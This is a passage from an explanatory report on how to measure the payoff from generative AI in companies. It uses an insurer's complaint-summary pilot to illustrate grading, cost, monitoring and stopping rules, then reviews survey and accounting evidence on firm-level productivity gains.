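| Measure | What it can hide | Measure to pair with it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: minutes per summary | The manager has to reopen the complaint to find a missing fact | Rework: summaries sent back, and everyone's total time until the complaint closes |
| Satisfaction: the customer's rating | A polite reply that settled nothing | Repeat contacts within 30 days |
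| Output: complaints closed per week | Quick but wrong decisions | Downstream results: decisions that the insurer or an ombudsman later reverses |

At Alibaba, ratings rose while repeat contacts didn't fall, so the second pair can easily give different answers.

Rework is easy to overlook because it often falls to someone outside the pilot. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Sarah Preum warns that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". The article reports that adapting drafts to each doctor's way of communicating could reduce editing by 26%. Unused drafts take time too. At the New York health system studied in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), staff used 19.4% of the drafts. The AI wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply.

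The UK guidance describes a hypothetical trial in which some civil servants use a language model to write briefing notes. They take three hours and 15 minutes per note, compared with four hours and 55 minutes for those without the model, and blind grading finds almost no difference in quality. But people in both groups write about five notes each, so the department would still have to find out what the model's users did with the more than eight hours each of them saved.

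### Use model graders with care

Grading 2,280 summaries at ten minutes each takes a person 380 hours. A second model could grade them instead, but its raw scores are misleading, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose the model accepts 90% of good summaries and 30% of faulty ones. If 98% of the summaries are good, it accepts 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 30%, or 88.8%, and so reports an error rate of 11.2% when the true rate is 2%. If the true rate were 4%, it would report 12.4%, so halving the true error rate lowers the reported rate by only 1.2 percentage points.

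The insurer can correct this if it knows how often the grader is right on good and on faulty summaries:

true share of good summaries = (share accepted + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1)

With 88.8% accepted, this gives 98%. But people have to grade summaries to get the 0.7 and 0.9. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 graded summaries, half of them faulty, narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points, which is too wide to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one. At an error rate of 4%, people would also have to read about 2,500 summaries to find 100 faulty ones. Planting errors is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

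A correction for a grader's errors on one model's answers can also be wrong for another model's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored graders on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. Using the same correction for different models on that subject could make the better model look worse, with high confidence in the wrong result.

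Model graders are also poor at noticing omissions, so the insurer should use one to flag suspicious summaries for people to read, and estimate the error rate from human grades of a random sample.

### Count the full cost

Suppose that in the trial, drafts save nine minutes per complaint, after counting the time handlers spend checking them. At $40 an hour, that is $6 per complaint, or $9,000 a month. Running the model costs much less, at 20 cents per complaint, or $300 a month. But MIT Sloan points out that the less obvious costs can be larger than the fee for the model.

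| Cost | One-off | Monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the model to the complaints system | $45,000 | |
| Grading the trial | $15,000 | |
| Training handlers | $10,000 | |
| Running the model | | $300 |
| Maintenance | | $3,500 |
| Checking live summaries | | $1,200 |
| Total | $70,000 | $5,000 |

The payback period is the one-off cost divided by the monthly saving minus the monthly cost. Here that is $70,000 / ($9,000 − $5,000), or 17.5 months. Usage bills tend to grow because staff find new things to ask once they have a tool. If handlers start asking the model questions about each complaint and the usage bill reaches $1,500 a month, the payback period rises to 25 months.

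The value of the saved time matters more. Nine minutes saved on a complaint are worth $6 only if the handler uses them productively or the insurer can manage with fewer hours. If half of that time goes unused, the benefit is $4,500 a month, which is less than the monthly costs, so the project never pays for itself. The per-item cost equation doesn't account for unused time, so a draft can be cheaper than a handler's summary by that measure even when the project loses money.

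### Why a successful pilot can become a failed rollout

Pilots often rely on volunteers, who tend to be keener than their colleagues and more patient with bad drafts. Project teams also tend to choose an office with tidy records. During the pilot, someone answers questions within the hour and fixes the instructions whenever a draft looks odd. At the New York health system, refining the instructions raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%. If an insurer moves its project team elsewhere after launch, it loses that attention just as less enthusiastic staff start using the tool.

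According to the UK guidance, early results may not hold at scale or over time. The insurer can test this by expanding in two stages. In the second stage, it picks offices at random, including reluctant ones, and gives them only the support it can keep providing permanently. If the saving falls from nine minutes to four, it should recalculate the payback using four minutes.

### Keep sampling after launch

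There is no settled method for monitoring a model in use. A report by the US standards agency NIST (2026) describes gaps in current practice and repeated calls for more guidance. But a basic check is simple. Each month, the insurer has people grade 180 randomly chosen summaries, which takes 30 hours.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* provides a useful template. Physicians graded 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes for four types of error and rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. Severity ratings keep one missed injury from getting lost among 50 clumsy phrases. The project also used the supplier's data on how much of each note physicians edited. This measure is easy to collect but ambiguous, because less editing can mean that the drafts have improved or that people have stopped reading them.

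When the supplier changes the model, the insurer should run the full test set again before switching and compare the results case by case. A new model that fixes ten old errors and makes eight new ones has a better average, but handlers won't be expecting the new errors. If the insurer uses a model to grade the answers and corrects its scores against human grades, people should also grade a sample of the new model's answers to update that correction.

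### Watch the reviewers

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are still checking properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants caught 28 of 71 such faults. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. Time was a better guide, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

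Obvious failures made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught half of the hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people did those 11 tasks, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the common worry that a run of good drafts makes people careless.

The doctors who missed most of the planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients were similarly overconfident. According to epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

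Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found over-reliance on AI mostly in experiments where participants had no stake in the task or the task didn't match their job. The four studies that found no such bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work. *For the record*, a review of clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review cut significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors are often visible nonsense, which is easier to catch than a fact missing from a fluent summary. Complaints handlers are experts doing their real job, so they may do better than the programmers, but the insurer needs to measure this.

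In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference, but people sceptical of AI caught more errors. The insurer should therefore let handlers fix a draft with as few clicks as possible and include some sceptics among its reviewers.

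The company running the pilot should also plant errors in about 20 draft summaries a month and count how many the handlers catch. Software should remove any they miss before the summaries reach a manager. Catching 14 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 46% to 88%, so a quarter's results are a better guide than a month's.

### Set the stopping rule in advance

The insurer should write the stopping rule before launch and name a person with the authority to apply it, because once staff depend on a tool, it is easy to find reasons to keep it for another month. The rule could be that handlers go back to writing summaries themselves if graders find eight or more serious errors in a month's sample of 180.

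If the true error rate is 2%, this rule causes a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate rises to 6%, the rule triggers in about 85% of months. A rise to 4% would trigger it in only about 43% of months, so the insurer should also set a quarterly limit. For some errors, the insurer should act after a single case. If a summary leaves out a customer's threat of suicide and the manager sends a routine refusal, the insurer should stop using the drafts that day and find out why nobody noticed.

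## What companies have gained so far

Studies of single tasks often find that people work 15% or 25% faster with a language model, but few companies can find a comparable gain in their accounts. In the best surveys, executives' estimates of how much AI has raised output per worker range from 0.3% over three years to 1.8% in a single year. Company accounts since 2023 show early signs of a gain, but it is hard to separate from the effects of slower hiring.

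### Why the company figure should be smaller

Part of the difference arises because the model helps only some employees. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 employees, of whom 150 answer customers. If a model makes those 150 people 15% more productive, as it did for the technical support staff that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the insurer can do the same work with about 130 of them. That frees about 2% of its workforce. If half of the freed time goes unused, the gain is about 1%, and the insurer still has to pay for the model.

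A gain that small is also hard to detect, because a company's sales per employee can easily rise or fall by 10% for unrelated reasons. If growth in sales per employee has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a study needs about 17,000 companies with AI and as many without it to detect a gain of 0.3% reliably.

### Pay and working hours in Denmark

The most reliable data on workers come from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked survey answers from about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces to government records of their pay, hours and jobs. They picked 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect most, including customer support, software development and clerical work, and compared how users and non-users had fared since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

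By December 2024, the average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2%. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't hire or lose staff at a different rate from other workplaces.

This is strong evidence about pay and employment but much weaker about productivity. If a claims handler answers 10% more letters and the insurer keeps the benefit, the handler's pay and hours stay the same. The researchers had company accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't check whether employers had gained in this way. The data also end before AI agents became common in offices.

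### Company accounts

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) looked for gains in the accounts of listed companies. They had a language model read transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. They counted a company as an adopter once its managers had described using or investing in AI in two consecutive quarters. They then matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that hadn't adopted AI. The table gives the difference in annual growth between the two groups, in percentage points.

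| | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 (could be chance) |
| Employees | −0.3 (could be chance) | −0.7 |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (marginally significant) |

The productivity J-curve predicts this change from a loss to a gain. But nearly half of the later gain comes from slower growth in staff, and a company that freezes hiring will usually raise its revenue per employee for a while, with or without AI. Managers cutting jobs also have a reason to tell investors about AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on these calls, even though its effect isn't clear in national data.

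Two other studies are more favourable. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4% without reducing employment. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms. The paper attributes them to capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment, software or other capital to work with. Companies have to pay for that capital, so a 4% gain in productivity could mean a much smaller gain in profit. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures AI investment by counting employees with AI skills, and finds that it was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not in the decade before. Both studies cover AI in general, so they don't isolate the effect of language models.

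The evidence on how AI affects hiring is mixed. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) used payment records from 21,559 US firms and found that the heaviest spenders on AI increased employment by about 10% after adopting it, while light spenders saw no significant change. Two of the three authors work for Ramp, the payments company that supplied the spending data. A firm that expects to grow may buy more of everything, including AI, so the spending may not have caused the growth.

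Random assignment avoids that problem, but experiments on whole businesses are rare. Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, describes one by Otis and colleagues with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. For five months, some owners had a GPT-4 assistant that gave business advice over WhatsApp, and the others had a standard written guide. The assistant had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by roughly 15%, while those that had been struggling did 8% to 10% worse.

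Economists disagree about whether AI has affected national productivity. Imas thinks that AI is starting to contribute, and cites figures from the economist Jason Furman that put US productivity growth at 2.8% over the latest year, compared with 2.2% a year over six years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect is small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is growing fast in a few AI-heavy industries, whose payrolls are shrinking. Most of a gain like that would not show up in a national average.

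### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and 89% said that AI had had no effect on their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. The average effect was a gain of 0.29%, or about 2.6% among firms that reported any effect. Both figures are imprecise because executives chose from broad ranges. The executives expected a further gain of 1.4% over the next three years. The researchers vet respondents unusually carefully. In the US and Britain, for example, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and don't pay them, whereas paid online surveys can attract many impostors.

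*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs and other senior financial executives, conducted at about the same time. When asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, the executives answered 1.8% on average. They were also asked how much AI had changed revenue and staff numbers, and subtracting the change in staff from the change in revenue gave a gain of only 0.6%.

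So these executives perceived a gain three times as large as the one their own revenue and staffing figures implied. They expected the implied gain to reach 1.8% in 2026, the same as the gain they had perceived in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the revenue may arrive a year late, but the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, who may have been too optimistic about 2025.

In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% said it had. Those forecasts were about jobs, not revenue, but their inaccuracy is a reason to wait for the 2026 accounts before relying on revenue forecasts.

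### McKinsey's survey and redesigned workflows

McKinsey's latest survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries in May and June. Of these, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Among respondents who use AI in their work, 80% said it had made them more productive.

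Companies are using more AI, but they are not reporting profits from it more often. Among respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% the year before. About 20% of all respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

About 6% of respondents to McKinsey's survey attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. McKinsey calls them high performers. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. McKinsey presents redesign as a way for other companies to turn individual gains into profit.

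This correlation may not mean that redesign caused the profits. Profitable companies can afford to redesign more, and good managers may be better at both redesigning work and making a profit. The same person reported the redesign and the profit, so an enthusiast could easily overstate both. McKinsey sells advice on this kind of change, so it has an interest in concluding that redesign raises profits.

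Only about one in six respondents who reported a workflow redesign were high performers. There were 92 high performers and 1,429 other respondents, so roughly 70 high performers and 360 others reported a redesign. The share is still much higher than the 2% or so among those who didn't report one, but a company that redesigns its workflows shouldn't expect to become a high performer.

### Why published success rates differ

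A manager who wants to know how often AI pays off can find almost any answer.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS | 60 technology executives at large US companies | Positive return in the past year | 90–100% |
| Wharton and GBK Collective | US business leaders, from managers up | Positive return | 80% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People at all levels in 97 countries | Some operating profit due to AI | 37% |
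| Wharton and GBK Collective | US business leaders, from managers up | Strongly positive return | 28% |
| PYMNTS | 60 technology executives at large US companies | A full return on the investment | 5–10% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People at all levels in 97 countries | At least 5% of operating profit, and significant value | 6% |
| Gartner | Heads of customer service | The return they had expected | 4% |

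Reported gains depend heavily on the respondents' jobs. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) is based on responses from 60 executives who were the main decision-makers on AI at their companies, so they were judging their own purchases. Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) describes a survey of 1,416 leaders and employees in which 73% of leaders said that workflows had changed significantly, but only 58% of entry- and mid-level employees agreed.

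The definition of success matters even more, because both PYMNTS rates come from the same 60 people. A department can also see a real return that is too small to affect the company's profit. McKinsey's respondents who saw no effect on overall profit still reported financial gains in particular functions.

The same project can show a loss or a gain depending on the period measured. The complaints pilot in the previous section cost $70,000 to set up and $5,000 a month to run, and it saved $9,000 a month. The insurer has lost $22,000 after one year but gained $74,000 after three. A manager who forgets the setup cost would report a positive return in the first month. Although the technology changes every few months, at least half of the firms in each industry that PYMNTS surveyed expected full payback to take five to six years.

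Wharton and GBK Collective, a market research firm, found strong returns in 35% of departments that measured AI's results by growth but only 13% of those that measured them by efficiency. Changing what a department measures won't make it more profitable. The gap may exist because sales departments have more to gain from AI, or because departments that are already growing prefer to measure growth.

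The consultancy Deloitte was more cautious in November, concluding that some firms are finally seeing a return but still lack insight into what works (Hale, 2026, *'The progress is real'*). If that is common, many of the returns reported in these surveys are probably based on impressions rather than calculations.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The most widely repeated figure comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which states that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI. Fortune (2025) describes investors mistaking the report for a verdict on AI as a whole.

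People use the 95% figure for at least three different claims. The first is that 95% of organisations get no return. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes another passage, in which 5% of integrated pilots are "extracting millions in value" and most of the rest have no measurable effect on profit and loss. According to Fortune's news story, about 5% of pilots rapidly increase revenue. A pilot that saves an insurer $200,000 a year wouldn't count as a success under the second or third claim, but its return is not zero. A company that never measured its return also can't report one, even if it gained something.

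The sample was also small and informal. Fortune, quoted in beSpacific's *MIT report*, says the researchers interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and examined 300 publicly known uses of AI. The original report gives lower numbers, with interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. If the 5% is a share of the 52 organisations, it amounts to two or three of them.

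The report's chart doesn't support a 95% failure rate for pilots. It shows that 20% of organisations had piloted an AI tool built for a specific task and 5% had put one into production. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot reached production, and most of the 95% counted as failures had never run one. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) makes a similar objection and quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, who called on the project to release its full data or retract the report.

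Many pilots fail, and some of the report's interviews may help explain why. But the 95% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of how often they fail, particularly for the agents and models of late 2026.

### Five explanations for the gap

Many companies seem to gain less from AI than their staff's experience with it would suggest, even after allowing for the arithmetic. There are five common explanations, and more than one can be true.

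| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| It is too early | Gains grow each year, and early adopters pull ahead |
| Staff save time, but the company doesn't use it | Tasks get faster, but output and staff numbers stay the same |
| Companies use AI for the wrong tasks | A few companies gain a lot, and others could catch up without better models |
| The measurements are poor | Perceived gains and recorded gains differ |
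| Customers get the benefit | Prices fall or service improves, but profits don't rise |

The change in company accounts after 2022 and the results of Babina and colleagues both fit the view that it is too early to see the full gains, because companies need time to adapt. However, the technology improved over the same years, so the gains so far may come from better models instead. Comparing early and late adopters that use the same models would help separate the two explanations.

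There is good evidence that companies waste some of the time their staff save. In Microsoft's trial of its office assistant, people spent less time on email but didn't complete more documents. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they put saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. But the other tasks may not be worth much. About 35% of the new AI-related work that people described was reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because their students used one.

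The startup experiment is the best evidence that companies choose the wrong tasks, since founders who studied more examples found more uses for the same models and earned more with them. Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains were most closely associated with developing products and reaching customers, not with cutting costs. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), executives say that most companies have given staff access to AI but haven't worked out what to do next. An insurer in that position will probably get faster emails, whether or not email is its bottleneck.

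Poor measurement could lead companies to miss a real gain or report one that doesn't exist. A clearer claims letter won't raise revenue, at least until customers renew their policies. Programmers in METR's study thought they were faster when they were slower. The finance chiefs' figures of 1.8% and 0.6% are consistent with either mistake. If companies are missing a real gain, measures such as complaints and repeat contacts should improve before revenue does.

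The last explanation, that competition passes the savings on to customers, has the least direct evidence. If every insurer can handle claims more cheaply, competition should push premiums down, and profits may end up where they started. Surveys of profit would record this as a failure, although customers are better off. Revenue per employee can also miss the gain, because it hardly changes if each employee handles 5% more policies and premiums fall by 5%. This explanation seems unlikely to account for much so far, because competitors can't pass on savings they haven't made yet, and most executives report no change in productivity.

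An insurer can partly test these explanations with its own records. If complaints handlers save nine minutes per complaint, but overtime, the backlog and the number of complaints each person closes stay the same, the company isn't using the time saved. If handlers close more complaints but customers still wait as long for a decision, another step in the process is causing the delay. If the cost per claim falls and premiums fall with it, the savings have gone to policyholders.
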